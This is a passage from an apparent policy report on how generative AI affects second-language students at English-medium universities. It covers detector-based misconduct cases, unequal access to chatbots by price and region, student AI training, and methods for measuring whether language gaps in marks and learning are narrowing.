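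The OIA expects the university to prove its case on the balance of probability, which means showing that misconduct is more likely than not. If a flag alone met this standard because 64 of the 100 flagged students in the first example were guilty, the university could convict all 100, including the 36 who were innocent. The 64% figure also depends on a guess about how many students cheat, and it does not distinguish one flagged student from another. A panel should therefore be able to give a reason that applies to the particular student's work. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education) quotes Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, as saying that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation".

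If the panel finds that the student broke a rule, it should explain the penalty and why a lighter one would not be enough. It should also consider whether the student misunderstood the rule because of their English. For a first or minor breach, the OIA favours teaching the student what the rules allow rather than punishing them. A detector may give the same score to an essay whose author exceeded a limit on rephrasing and to one written entirely by a chatbot, but these are different breaches.

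Finally, the university should count how many second-language students and how many others it flags, accuses and penalises, which means recording first language as well as nationality. Do recommends that universities also publish the false-positive rate they assume. Few outsiders can check these figures at present. Anglia Ruskin University in England refused a request for information about investigations that cited a particular detector, and the UK's information regulator accepted that the information was commercially sensitive (ICO, *Anglia Ruskin University Higher Education Corporation*, 2026). Universities can still choose to publish such figures, and their contracts with detector suppliers should not prevent this.

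## Providing tools and training to all students

Allowing students to correct their English with AI does little for those who cannot access a good model. Access depends on the price of a subscription, the student's country and internet connection, and what the university has paid for. Students also differ in how well they use the tools, and second-language students need a few skills that their classmates do not.

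### Prices and free plans

The best-known chatbots have free plans with usage limits, and their providers charge monthly for more messages, stronger models or both. A student who reaches the limit has to wait or use a smaller model. Switching to a smaller model is a minor problem in Spanish but a serious one in Yoruba, which small models handle much worse than large ones. Where the limit counts tokens, students whose languages need more tokens for the same text also reach it sooner.

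AI providers have begun to sell cheaper plans in poorer countries. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its ChatGPT Go plan, which has higher message limits than the free one, to 16 more Asian countries, including Vietnam and Pakistan, at under $5 a month, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go to 16 new Asian markets*. Google had launched a similar plan in Indonesia a month earlier and soon offered it in over 40 countries, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). In the United States, fuller access has long usually cost $20 a month. The table compares a $5 plan and a $20 plan with approximate World Bank figures for average income per person in 2024.

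| | Average monthly income | $5 plan | $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Vietnam | $375 | 1.3% | 5% |
| Pakistan | $120 | 4% | 17% |

The discounted plan in Pakistan still costs about eight times as large a share of the average income as the full plan does in Britain. Most students also live on much less than the national average. A Vietnamese student in Leeds may be less able to afford a subscription than one in Hanoi, since the family earns a Vietnamese income but the student probably pays the British price.

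### Countries where providers do not offer their services

Even universities with enough money cannot buy a tool for their students where the provider refuses to sell it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* included Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Anthropic also excludes China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cited legal, regulatory and security risks. These exclusions affect a large part of English-medium instruction, since mainland China has many English-taught programmes and Hong Kong's universities teach mainly in English. Students on the mainland do have Chinese chatbots, which have grown partly because American ones are absent, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

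The physicist Edward Witten ran into Claude's regional restriction on 17 November 2026, during a lecture on black holes at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Pictures shared on social media show him opening Claude and getting a notice that it was not available in the region. Two weeks earlier, he had thanked Claude Opus 5.5 in a paper for help with many details of the research. 森焱 (2026), in *菲爾茲獎物理學家科大演講開 Claude 遇地區限制 香港不在支援名單*, reported the incident and noted that Anthropic supports Japan, Singapore and Taiwan but not Hong Kong.

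Anthropic had tightened its wording only days before. From 12 November, its policy also explicitly bars the Hong Kong staff of overseas companies from using Claude (森焱, 2026, *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制*). If Anthropic treats universities the same way, a British university's licence would not cover its lecturers or students while they are in Hong Kong.

Google, by contrast, announced on 16 March 2026 that it would open its Gemini chatbot to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Leung (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini AI chatbot is finally available in Hong Kong* that users there no longer needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides where a person is connecting from. Both changes came within one year, so a university should read the providers' current lists before signing a contract and before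 each renewal.

The restrictions also affect students whose campus is in a supported country. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, people who pay by a method from an unsupported country will lose access, so a Chinese student in Melbourne who pays with a card from a Chinese bank is at risk. A device that has connected from an unsupported region may also keep showing an error after its owner returns to a supported one, though clearing the browser's stored data usually fixes this. A master's student who spends the summer in Shanghai writing a dissertation has no permitted way to use ChatGPT there.

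Many students in places OpenAI does not support will use a VPN anyway, but a university should not advise it. OpenAI may suspend the account of anyone who connects from such a place, and the student could lose months of saved conversations, which may be their best evidence in a misconduct case.

### Poor connections

*Responsible integration of generative AI in university English language learning* (Agemso, 2026) reports that 60% of 124 first-year students at Mattu University in Ethiopia agreed that limited internet access affected their use of AI. Agemso drew the students at random from class lists in an English course, which makes the figure more reliable than most in this field, though it describes one university. In the lessons Agemso observed, students without a dependable device or connection could not take a full part in activities that used AI.

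A subscription for each of these students would change little. A lecturer with one good internet connection could do more by preparing bilingual glossaries or elaborated readings and handing them out on paper. The model's output then needs checking only once, and nobody needs internet access during class.

### Three ways to provide a tool

The simplest arrangement is a licence that gives everyone the same chatbot. In early 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, covering some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $33 a person, or $1.80 a month. At the same rate, a university of 20,000 people would pay about $430,000 a year, though a smaller buyer may not get that price.

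Besides saving money, a common licence helps second-language students because the university can test one model in their languages, set it to British or Indian spelling, and tell markers exactly what help students had. The drawback is that any weakness in the supplier's model affects everyone. A university with many Kazakh speakers, for example, should check before signing that the model writes Kazakh reliably, since some translation systems have produced Russian instead.

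A university can instead build its own platform. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou, which teaches in English and admits 4,000–5,000 Chinese students a year, launched XIPU AI in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Such a platform needs an underlying model, and OpenAI does not support software connections to its models from places not on its list of supported locations. In 2023, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology avoided this restriction by using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. A university can lose this access if either company changes its terms.

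If a university runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no provider can switch off its copy, and student data stays on campus. The costs are mainly hardware and staff. The university has to buy enough capacity for the week before essays are due, and much of it will go unused over the summer. For a campus in Suzhou, where nearly all students speak Chinese, the loss in quality would be small. In Ethiopia or Tanzania, the same choice would protect students from a failing international connection but give them a model that is much weaker in Amharic or Swahili.

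The third choice is to leave students to find their own tools, which costs the university nothing. It also lets a speaker of a small language pick whichever model handles that language best. But only students who have money and know how the models differ can benefit. One mathematics student in Suzhou described asking several models the same question, getting different answers, and not knowing which was correct.

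A university could compromise by paying for subscriptions only for students who cannot afford them. If 3,000 of the 20,000 qualified for a $5 plan, the bill would be at most $180,000 a year, less than half the cost of the licence. Assessing applications would reduce the saving, and students from abroad often cannot prove their family's income in the form that a British hardship fund expects.

For a university with students from many countries, a licence for one strong commercial model seems the best use of the money, with a small fund for students whose language it handles badly. On a campus in mainland China, an open-weight or Chinese commercial model makes more sense. Leaving students to get their own tools is hard to defend at a university that permits AI in assessed work, because marks then depend partly on what students can pay.

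### AI skills among students taught in English

The most detailed survey, *Mapping GenAI Literacy* (Zhou, Curle and Zou, 2025), comes from the same university in Suzhou. It asked 347 undergraduates (157 in engineering, 103 in mathematics and 87 in humanities or social sciences) to rate themselves from 1 to 5 on basic technical knowledge, communicating with AI, using it creatively, judging its answers and using it ethically. Engineering students rated themselves higher than both other groups on everything except ethics, where the differences were not significant. Mathematics students rated themselves about the same as humanities and social science students.

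Zhou, Curle and Zou then used a statistical method to group students with similar scores into three profiles, separately for engineers and other students. The table gives the share of students in each profile and, in brackets, their average self-rating for basic technical knowledge.

| Profile | Engineering | Mathematics, humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 16% (2.92) | 16% (2.25) |
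| Balanced | 55% (3.47) | 59% (2.90) |
| Proficient | 29% (4.38) | 25% (4.06) |

Each profile includes a similar share of engineers and of other students, but within every profile the engineers rate themselves higher. Discipline accounts for only about 7% of the variation in overall scores. In the weakest profile, 25 of the 55 students were engineers, so a university that trains only humanities students would miss many who need help. Selecting students for English support by nationality also misses many who need it.

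The students rated their own skill, so an engineer who has taken an AI course may be more confident without getting better answers. The weakest group rated themselves highest on judging AI's answers, which could reflect caution or a mistake. The study also included only volunteers who had already used generative AI, so it missed the students furthest behind.

English proficiency may affect students' use of AI less than one would expect. Zhou, Curle and Zou cite a 2024 study by Mai and Van Hanh in which EMI students' proficiency did not significantly affect how much they used AI for explanations, ideas and writing. Proficiency could still affect how well they used it.

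Older surveys of students' familiarity with generative AI are out of date. For *ChatGPT and Co-Constructed Learning*, Day (2026) surveyed a class of 103 postgraduates at a Sino-British joint-venture university in 2023 and received 88 replies. Only 37% agreed that they knew what ChatGPT was and 25% that they had tried it for study, although 85% expected AI to change how students learn. By contrast, all the students Liu later interviewed in Belgium used generative AI.

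Where resources are scarcer, students often feel confident using AI but still want guidance. In Ethiopia, 75% of Agemso's respondents felt able to use AI on their own, yet 65% said they needed their instructors' help to use it effectively, and only 55% said they understood how to use it ethically. Five of the six instructors also wanted training. In Kazakhstan, *Exploring the Role of ChatGPT in Language and Literacy Practices* (Aypay, 2024) found that nine first-year students at an EMI university used ChatGPT both to learn English and to work out what academic writing should look like. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a chatbot may be teaching new students the conventions of their subject before any lecturer does.

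### What training should contain

General AI courses explain how models work and warn that they can invent facts. Second-language students need this too, but the studies of learner English and of AI editing suggest that they also need skills a general course is likely to leave out. These skills are easiest to teach with the students' own work.

In a first session, each student could take a question they recently asked in English and rewrite it in their first language, including everything they had wanted to say. They then put both versions to the university's chatbot and compare the replies. Students who see a better answer to the fuller question will learn more from it than from advice about prompts. Those whose first language has few speakers may get a worse reply, which they also need to know. They can then correct only the spelling and punctuation of the English version and see whether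 that is enough to improve the answer.

In the second exercise, students would ask the chatbot to improve a paragraph they have written and, in a separate request, to list and explain the errors in the original. They would then mark every place where the improved version makes a stronger claim than the original, such as where "may" has become "will". The second-language students at Boston University rarely asked for explanations, so practice in asking for them could change that habit.

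Students also need to know what to do when two answers conflict, as they did for the mathematician in Suzhou. Checking the set reading is better than asking a third model, since models often make the same mistakes. A bilingual glossary makes the relevant point quicker to find. Training should end by applying the department's rule on AI to the paragraph the student has just revised and reminding the student to save the draft.

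Universities should offer at least one training session in the languages most common among their students. Students who need a workshop on coping with English will struggle to follow one taught in fast English. Zhou, Curle and Zou held their interviews in Chinese and added Chinese notes to their questionnaire, although English makes up more than 90% of the language use on the campus they studied.

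### Whether training works

There is little evidence that training improves students' work. After a demonstration and discussion of ChatGPT in Day's class, 57% of students agreed that it might be a useful teacher, but this measures opinion rather than work, and there were no earlier answers to compare. In Ethiopia, 80% of students thought more training would improve their learning, which shows demand for training. The Suzhou engineering students' higher ratings could come from their courses or from the kind of student who chooses engineering. Zhou, Curle and Zou call for studies that follow students over time and test particular kinds of teaching.

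A university that has to phase in its training anyway can run such a test at almost no extra cost. It could randomly assign second-language students to training in October or February. In January, both groups would do the same two tasks, using the chatbot to understand a difficult reading and answering questions on a different reading without it.

With 200 students in each group, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 400 in each. If the university assigns whole seminar groups instead of individuals, it will need more students, since classmates share a tutor and tend to resemble each other. It should also count everyone it assigned to the October sessions as part of the trained group, including those who never came. Otherwise that group will consist of the keenest students, and the comparison will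 overestimate the effect of the training.

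## Measuring whether the gap between students narrows or widens

A trial can show whether one round of training worked, but it is harder to tell whether second-language students are catching up with their classmates. Researchers who have studied similar gaps report opposite results, and they often measured different things. Some looked at the work students handed in, some at marks, and some at what students could do once they no longer had the AI.

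### Three gaps

Suppose a course has an essay written at home and a supervised exam, both marked out of 100. The gap on each is the average mark for other students minus the average mark for second-language students.

| | Other students | Second-language students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, before AI | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| Essay, written with AI | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Exam, before AI | 66 | 58 | 8 |
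| Exam, after a year of using AI for coursework | 66 | 58 | 8 |

AI has cut the gap between first- and second-language students from 8 points to 2 in submitted work, but the gap is still 8 points when they work unaided. Essay marks rose for both groups, so a lecturer who saw only the essays would conclude that everyone had improved and that the second-language students had nearly caught up.

The gap in course marks depends on how much each part counts. If the gap is 2 points on the essay and 8 on the rest, and the essay makes up a share *w* of the mark, the overall gap is 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 6*w*. It is 3.2 points if the essay counts for 80% and 6.8 if it counts for 20%. If a department moved from the first weighting to the second to discourage cheating, the gap would more than double, even though no student's abilities had changed.

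Markers can also give marks that don't reflect the quality of the work. For example, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, so better English can fail to earn a better mark.

The spread of the scores matters as well. If AI tools made essays more alike and the standard deviation of their marks fell from 10 to 5, a gap that shrank from 8 points to 2 would have gone from 0.8 of a standard deviation to 0.4. The gap would have fallen by three quarters in points but only by half relative to the spread, and the relative figure is the better guide when a university awards scholarships by rank.

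### The gap in submitted work

The largest study of student writing found the gap shrank, but it is an early result from weaker models. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Whose ChatGPT?*, analysed 1,140,328 posts that 16,791 undergraduates wrote for online class discussions at an American public university between autumn 2021 and March 2024. They identified linguistically disadvantaged students in three ways: international status, a home language other than English, and a low writing score on entry. Software scored each post for readability, vocabulary range and sentence complexity.

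Before ChatGPT, the disadvantaged groups scored 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations below their classmates, depending on the group and the measure. They improved by an average of 0.04 standard deviations more than their classmates in the first half of 2023, and 0.09 more by the winter of 2023–24. On some measures, this closed or reversed the gap.

Richer students gained slightly more. Students from low-income families improved by 0.025 standard deviations less than those from better-off families, and students whose parents had not been to college improved by 0.015 less than those whose parents had. Some individual estimates showed the opposite. KQED's *Who Are the Biggest Early Beneficiaries of ChatGPT?* describes the writing of well-off international students as having "transformed markedly", which is hard to reconcile with differences this small. It also quotes Mark Warschauer, an education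 professor at the University of California, Irvine, who expects the income difference to fade and the language gains to last.

Yu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used AI. They compared students' posts with their own earlier ones, so some of the narrowing could be the ordinary progress of people living and studying in English. The gains grew as ChatGPT spread, though, which weakens that explanation. A more serious limit is that the software scored only surface features of the language, so posts that made no sense could still score well. The posts could also be a single sentence long and hardly affected grades. Yu told KQED that more and more students in Yu's classes were handing in typical AI output that "seems reasonable but doesn't make a lot of sense".

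Experiments from 2025 also suggest that the gap narrows. In one, students wrote one essay with AI and one without, and the weaker writers gained more from AI. The stronger writers did not seem to use AI in more sophisticated ways, contrary to what people who expect a widening gap would predict. In another, graduate students trained to use AI spent 56.7% less time writing, and the gains in quality were clearer for second-language writers. Both experiments measured these gains while students were using AI.

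Studies of learners of English suggest that AI writing help mainly benefits those with the weakest English. Liang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI-assisted writing's differential impact on EFL learners and implications for adaptive instruction*, found a significant improvement only in the low-proficiency group of Chinese university students. But with 17 students in three groups, only a very large gain could have reached significance, so the intermediate and advanced students may have improved too.

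*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 Hong Kong secondary pupils who wrote stories with early language models in 2022 and 46 who wrote articles with later, more capable ones. The later models raised weaker writers' scores and widened their vocabulary, which may have hidden how well they could write alone. Human markers tended to give lower ratings to compositions with more AI text. The two groups did different tasks, so the later models may not explain the whole difference.

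The main evidence that AI does not narrow the gap in submitted work comes from an experiment on job applications. In *Bridging or broadening Gaps?*, 327 native and non-native writers of English in the United States drafted a cover letter, then received AI-written text that was randomly assigned to use either simple or advanced vocabulary. They could use as much of it as they liked. Non-native writers took more from the simple version and native writers more from the advanced one, so the same offer of help can leave the two groups with different letters. The difference in how much they took was largest among people with little confidence in their writing.

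Nobody judged which letters were better, though, and an employer might prefer the plain ones. Non-native writers may also have had a good reason to choose simple sentences, since it is easier to check that they say what you mean. For a university that wants students to control their own arguments, that choice looks more like good judgement than a failure to benefit.

### The gap in marks

Better writing has not clearly changed who gets good grades. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, studied 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest from 2016 to 2025. They used syllabuses to work out how much of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work, such as take-home essays and problem sets. If students were letting AI do this work, grades should have risen more in the courses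 where it counted most towards the final grade.

The pandemic makes this hard to test, because universities moved to online teaching and lenient marking shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore estimated the effect under two assumptions. If the pandemic no longer affected grades by 2023, AI raised grades in fully unsupervised courses by 0.01 points on a four-point scale, compared with fully supervised ones. If the pandemic's effect persisted in full, the rise was 0.07 points. They could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from B− to B.

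They then divided students into thirds by their first-term grades, to see whether a small average effect hid gains for one group and losses for another. The table gives the estimated effect on each third, in grade points.

| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| If pandemic effects had vanished | −0.062 | −0.020 | 0.032 |
| If pandemic effects had persisted | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

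None of these figures differs significantly from zero, and Zumel Dumlao and colleagues conclude that AI neither narrowed nor widened the gap between better-prepared and less-prepared students. The second row supports this conclusion well. The first row shows a difference of 0.09 between the strongest and weakest students, and its margin of error is wide enough that AI could have widened the gap modestly.

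The study does not record first language, and previous grades are a poor substitute for it. Many international students arrive with excellent school results and a narrow English vocabulary, so second-language students are probably spread across all three thirds. This kind of analysis could therefore miss an effect specific to them.

The syllabuses also show large changes in how courses weight unsupervised work. For the median enrolled student, it made up half or less of the grade before the pandemic, almost all of the grade in the autumn of 2020, and about 60% when ChatGPT came out. In the invented course above, cutting that share from 100% to 60% would by itself raise the gap in marks from 2 points to 4.4.

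Two other universities did see higher grades. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a research university in Texas. The share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points more in courses where all the work was writing and coding than in courses with no such work. The shares of C, D and failing grades did not change. According to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), the rise was most common where students did written tasks at home.

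The other study, by Hausman and colleagues, covered about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. As Zumel Dumlao and colleagues summarise it, grades in courses assessed mostly by take-home work rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100, with the largest gains around the 25th percentile. Weaker students in Israel moved towards the middle, while in Texas more students reached the top grade. The Israeli pattern would narrow a language gap if second-language students tended to have lower marks. The Texan pattern could narrow or widen the gap, depending on which students moved up to an A. Neither study reports results by first language. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues add that their own estimates mostly do not differ significantly from those of the other two studies, and that the Israeli result disappears in the strictest version of the analysis.

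The stable marks in Warwick's psychology reports fit the Midwestern result, but they come from one department and are not broken down by language group.

### The gap in unaided work

Whether students learn less when they use AI seems to depend on what they use it for. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, with or without AI. The students had 35 minutes to read about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They then took a short test, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help.

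Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, and their unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better, but both results fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes attribute roughly a fifth of the first lead to cheating, because students who had been using ChatGPT were more likely to keep using it during the test. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

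They also read the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The scores below are in standard deviations relative to students who had no AI.

| | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later | First unaided test | Unaided test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI explained | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
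| AI did the work | 1.50 | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it as a tutor handed in ordinary essays, though they seem to have kept most of what they learned. These are real data in which aided and unaided work diverge.

This evidence is weaker than the main result, since students chose how to use AI and the 9% were probably only six or seven people. Contractor and Reyes found support in other experiments. They identified six that randomly steered learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, and the steering raised later test scores in four.

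Other studies find that learning suffered. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students wrote a program with AI and 26 without. The AI group scored 0.41 on a quiz about their own work and the other group scored 0.53, and the difference was the same 48 hours later. Twelve of the 29 AI users could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 other students. The quiz partly measured memory of a particular program, and a student can forget the code but still know how to write it.

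*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested skill more directly. In its second experiment, 349 people practised fractions with an AI assistant and 318 without. Everyone then had to solve the last three problems alone, and those who had used the assistant were less persistent and did worse.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports the same split on a larger scale. After ChatGPT's release, students appeared to do better on mathematical word problems when unsupervised but did worse in supervised tests. A university that compared only the unsupervised scores would have recorded an improvement.

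None of these studies divides its results by first language. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a group gap, dividing 1,174 Argentine adults by education. The participants read an email from a fictional boss, analysed several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem. The more educated group outperformed the less educated one by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it.

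Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. Among the people who had used it, the more educated were ahead by 0.200. The follow-up was a different and shorter test, so this gap can't be compared directly with the earlier unaided gap of 0.548. Having used AI raised the less educated group's follow-up scores by 0.171 and the other group's by a smaller amount, so the gap on the same questions among people who never had AI must have been about 0.37 or less. AI closed three quarters of the gap while people were using it but, at best, less than half of it afterwards.

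People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies however much effort they put in, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had worked hard at the task. The follow-up came within minutes, so it cannot show whether the gain would have lasted a term.

### Checked materials and missing students

One university study did find that the gap in exam marks narrowed. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university, with 85 students in each of two years. In the second year, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn the slides and readings for one half of the course into podcasts, questions and answers, and study guides. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything before release. The other half had none of these materials. Each half was worth 50 marks in a two-hour exam.

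Marks in the half of the course with the materials were 2.34 higher than predicted from the other half. The lowest fifth of marks accounted for about three quarters of this average gain, and there was no sign of a gain among the best students. The share of marks below 30 out of 50, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected.

Almost half of that last figure comes from the part of the course that had no materials, where the number of marks below 30 rose from 6 to 16, while in the other part it fell from 20 to 9. Students may have spent their revision time on the half with the podcasts and neglected the other. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge this possibility but point out that students' marks in the two halves became more closely related, when such a shift should have made them less so. That change could be due to chance.

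They did not break marks down by language either. One student who worked in a second language told the interviewer that they missed perhaps a fifth of each lecture because people spoke fast, but could pause and replay the podcast. This is a plausible reason for second-language students to gain more than others, but it would apply to any good recording, whether or not AI had made it.

Many second-language students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now skip the writing classes recommended to them. Grunwald (2026), in *The Temptations and Risks Posed to Multilingual Communicators Posed By Generative AI*, reports that MIT recommended a basic academic writing course to more than 40 new students in August 2025, but only five had taken it by the following spring. Grunwald, who works in the programme that teaches the course, thinks AI is the only thing that has changed, and worries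 that students now let software fix their English instead of learning to write.

Grunwald calls the evidence circumstantial, and some of it points away from AI as the cause. The programme's classes were almost full in autumn 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, following an appeal to departments to support them. In an earlier survey, more than 80% of students who had not yet taken a recommended class said they would be more likely to take one if their department promoted it. Departments' lack of encouragement could therefore explain much of the decline. But if AI is a cause, studies of submitted work would miss the effect, because students who skipped the course might hand in better essays than those who took it.

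### Which studies identify first language

Very few of these studies can answer a question about second-language students directly.

| Study | How it groups people | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | International status, home language, writing score on entry | Surface quality of submitted posts |
| *Bridging or broadening Gaps?* | Native or non-native writer | Which AI text people used |
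| Liang, Wang and Wu | English proficiency, all second-language | Writing after training with AI |
| Susanto and colleagues | Second-language pupils at different levels | Writing done with AI |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | Earlier grades and test scores | Course grades |
| Cruces and colleagues | Level of education | One task with AI, one without |
| Contractor and Reyes | Use of AI | Unaided tests and essays |
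| Dang and Nguyen | Exam marks | Exam marks |

None of these studies compares the unaided work of second-language students with that of their classmates before and after both groups began using AI. Claims that AI is closing or widening the language gap in learning therefore rest on studies that measured other things.

### The arguments for narrowing and widening

People who expect AI to narrow the gap argue that it removes most of the disadvantage for second-language students who understand their subject but cannot write about it clearly in English. Native speakers gain less because they need less help with the language. Cruces and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that AI substituted for skills that less educated people lacked. Supporters can also point to evidence that those who need the help are using it. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists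 in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries between 2021 and 2024, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones.

The tools may also free time for learning. The Middlebury students who had AI spent about five percentage points less of their time on writing and about four more on reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more. A student who reads English slowly could use a few hours saved on correcting prepositions to read another article. Some would also ask why unaided English should be the standard at all, since graduates will have these tools in most jobs.

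Generative AI may widen the gap between students because they have to check its output. Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the knowledge and effort a learner needs to tell good AI output from bad before learning from it. Students with less knowledge, time or confidence are least able to carry this burden, and Dang and Nguyen name studying in a second language as one reason students may have less time and confidence. They cite an experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received similar advice from an AI mentor. The stronger entrepreneurs gained and the weaker ones lost because they followed different advice. Dang and Nguyen could not test this explanation with their own data, since no group received the same materials unchecked.

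Second-language students might find it especially hard to notice errors in fluent English. Unequal access adds to the problem. Kapoor reports that, in a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American undergraduates, low-income students used AI less.

The other argument that the gap will widen is that second-language students have the most English still to learn, so they lose the most practice if software writes for them. The chat logs from Boston University are worrying because second-language students there seldom asked for explanations, the use associated with lasting gains at Middlebury. But the Boston students who asked for revisions of their own drafts still had to write something first, and 13 students are too few to represent second-language students in general.

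The two sides mostly agree that AI narrows the gap in submitted work, and the evidence for this is good. They disagree about what students do with the effort that AI saves them. If students put it into reading and asking questions, as most of the Middlebury students seem to have done, the gap in what they can do without AI could shrink as well, but if they just work less, those who practise least will fall behind.

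How much that matters depends on how a university assesses students. A university that allows AI in all assessed work can treat unaided English as one skill among several, but one that returns to supervised exams because of AI makes unaided English more important just as students are practising it less. Second-language students could then end up with a larger gap in marks than they had before ChatGPT. In the invented course, the gap would return to 8 points if the exam counted for the whole mark, or go higher if a year of relying on AI had slowed second-language students' progress in English.

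### A plan a university could run

To measure all three gaps, the university needs a record of which students speak English as a second language. It should ask every new student which languages they used at home and at school, and give everyone a short test of English vocabulary and reading speed. The British study suggests that the test result matters more than whether a student is classed as a second-language speaker. The test also guards against mistaking a change in admissions for an effect of AI. If the university raised its IELTS entry requirement from 6.0 to 6.5, the gap would probably narrow even if AI had no effect.

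The university can most easily measure the gap with marks it already has, calculating it separately for supervised exams and unsupervised coursework in every year since 2019. If the coursework gap falls from 8 marks to 2 while the exam gap stays at 8, this suggests that students are getting help with the work but that the help is not affecting their ability. Fixing the assessment weights at their 2019 levels, as Zumel Dumlao and colleagues did when classifying courses, keeps changes in assessment from being mistaken for changes in students. The graph should include 2020 to 2022, but those years should not serve as the baseline.

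A department cannot tell from official marks alone whether students' work has improved, so it also needs lecturers to mark essays blind. It could take 100 essays from before ChatGPT and 100 from the current year, half of each set by second-language students, all answering similar questions. Lecturers would mark the 200 in random order, with names and dates removed. If the gap between the two groups has closed in the blind marks but not in the official ones, the department should look at how its staff mark fluent work by students they think of as weak writers.

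Measuring the gap between students when they work unaided requires a new test, given in October and again in May. Under supervision, students would read an unfamiliar passage from their subject, answer questions and write a short explanation in English. After 30 minutes, an invigilator could have them mark their place and then let them finish. One sitting would then give both a timed and an untimed score, which separates slow reading from poor understanding. Half of each group should take version A in October and version B in May, and the other half the reverse, in case one version is harder.

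Students could do a similar task with the university's chatbot on the same day as the unaided one. The results would show the aided and unaided gaps for the same people, which coursework cannot do. Supervision has to be strict, given what happened in the first Middlebury test. A questionnaire is not a substitute. When Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much it would have raised their scores, the average guess was 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9.

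The number of students needed is manageable. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the October and May scores correlate at 0.7. Students' changes in score then have a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 7.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the gap, the university needs about 105 students in each group who take both tests. To detect a 2-point change, it needs about 235. If a quarter of students miss the second test, it should start with 140 per group for a 3-point change or 315 for a 2-point change. Testing two different cohorts once each would take about 350 students per group per year to detect a 3-point change, because the differences between individuals would not cancel out.

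A change between October and May is not necessarily due to AI. The Chinese students in Trenkic and Warmington's study fell further behind the British students in reading speed years before generative AI chatbots were available. To find the cause, the university needs to run an experiment. It could randomly assign seminar groups to receive checked AI study materials in either the first or second half of a course, then compare the groups on an exam covering both halves. This would improve on the economics study, which provided materials for only one half of the course, because any shift in revision time would show up as a loss in the half each group studied without the materials.

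A year later, the university could also ask for permission to read a sample of chat logs and sort them by whether the AI explained something or did the work for the student. This would show whether second-language students really ask for fewer explanations than their classmates. At Middlebury, a person and a language model sorted conversations this way and agreed on 82% to 87% of them.

Averages can hide changes among the students the university is most concerned about. Dang and Nguyen recommend reporting how many students fall below each grade boundary that matters for progression and jobs. In their course, removing the five weakest students from the comparison year cut the average gain from 2.34 marks to 1.56, which was no longer significant, but the change at the upper-second boundary stayed at about 21 points. A university should report the numbers below each boundary separately for second-language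 students and others. It should also count withdrawals, because the gap can also narrow when struggling students leave.

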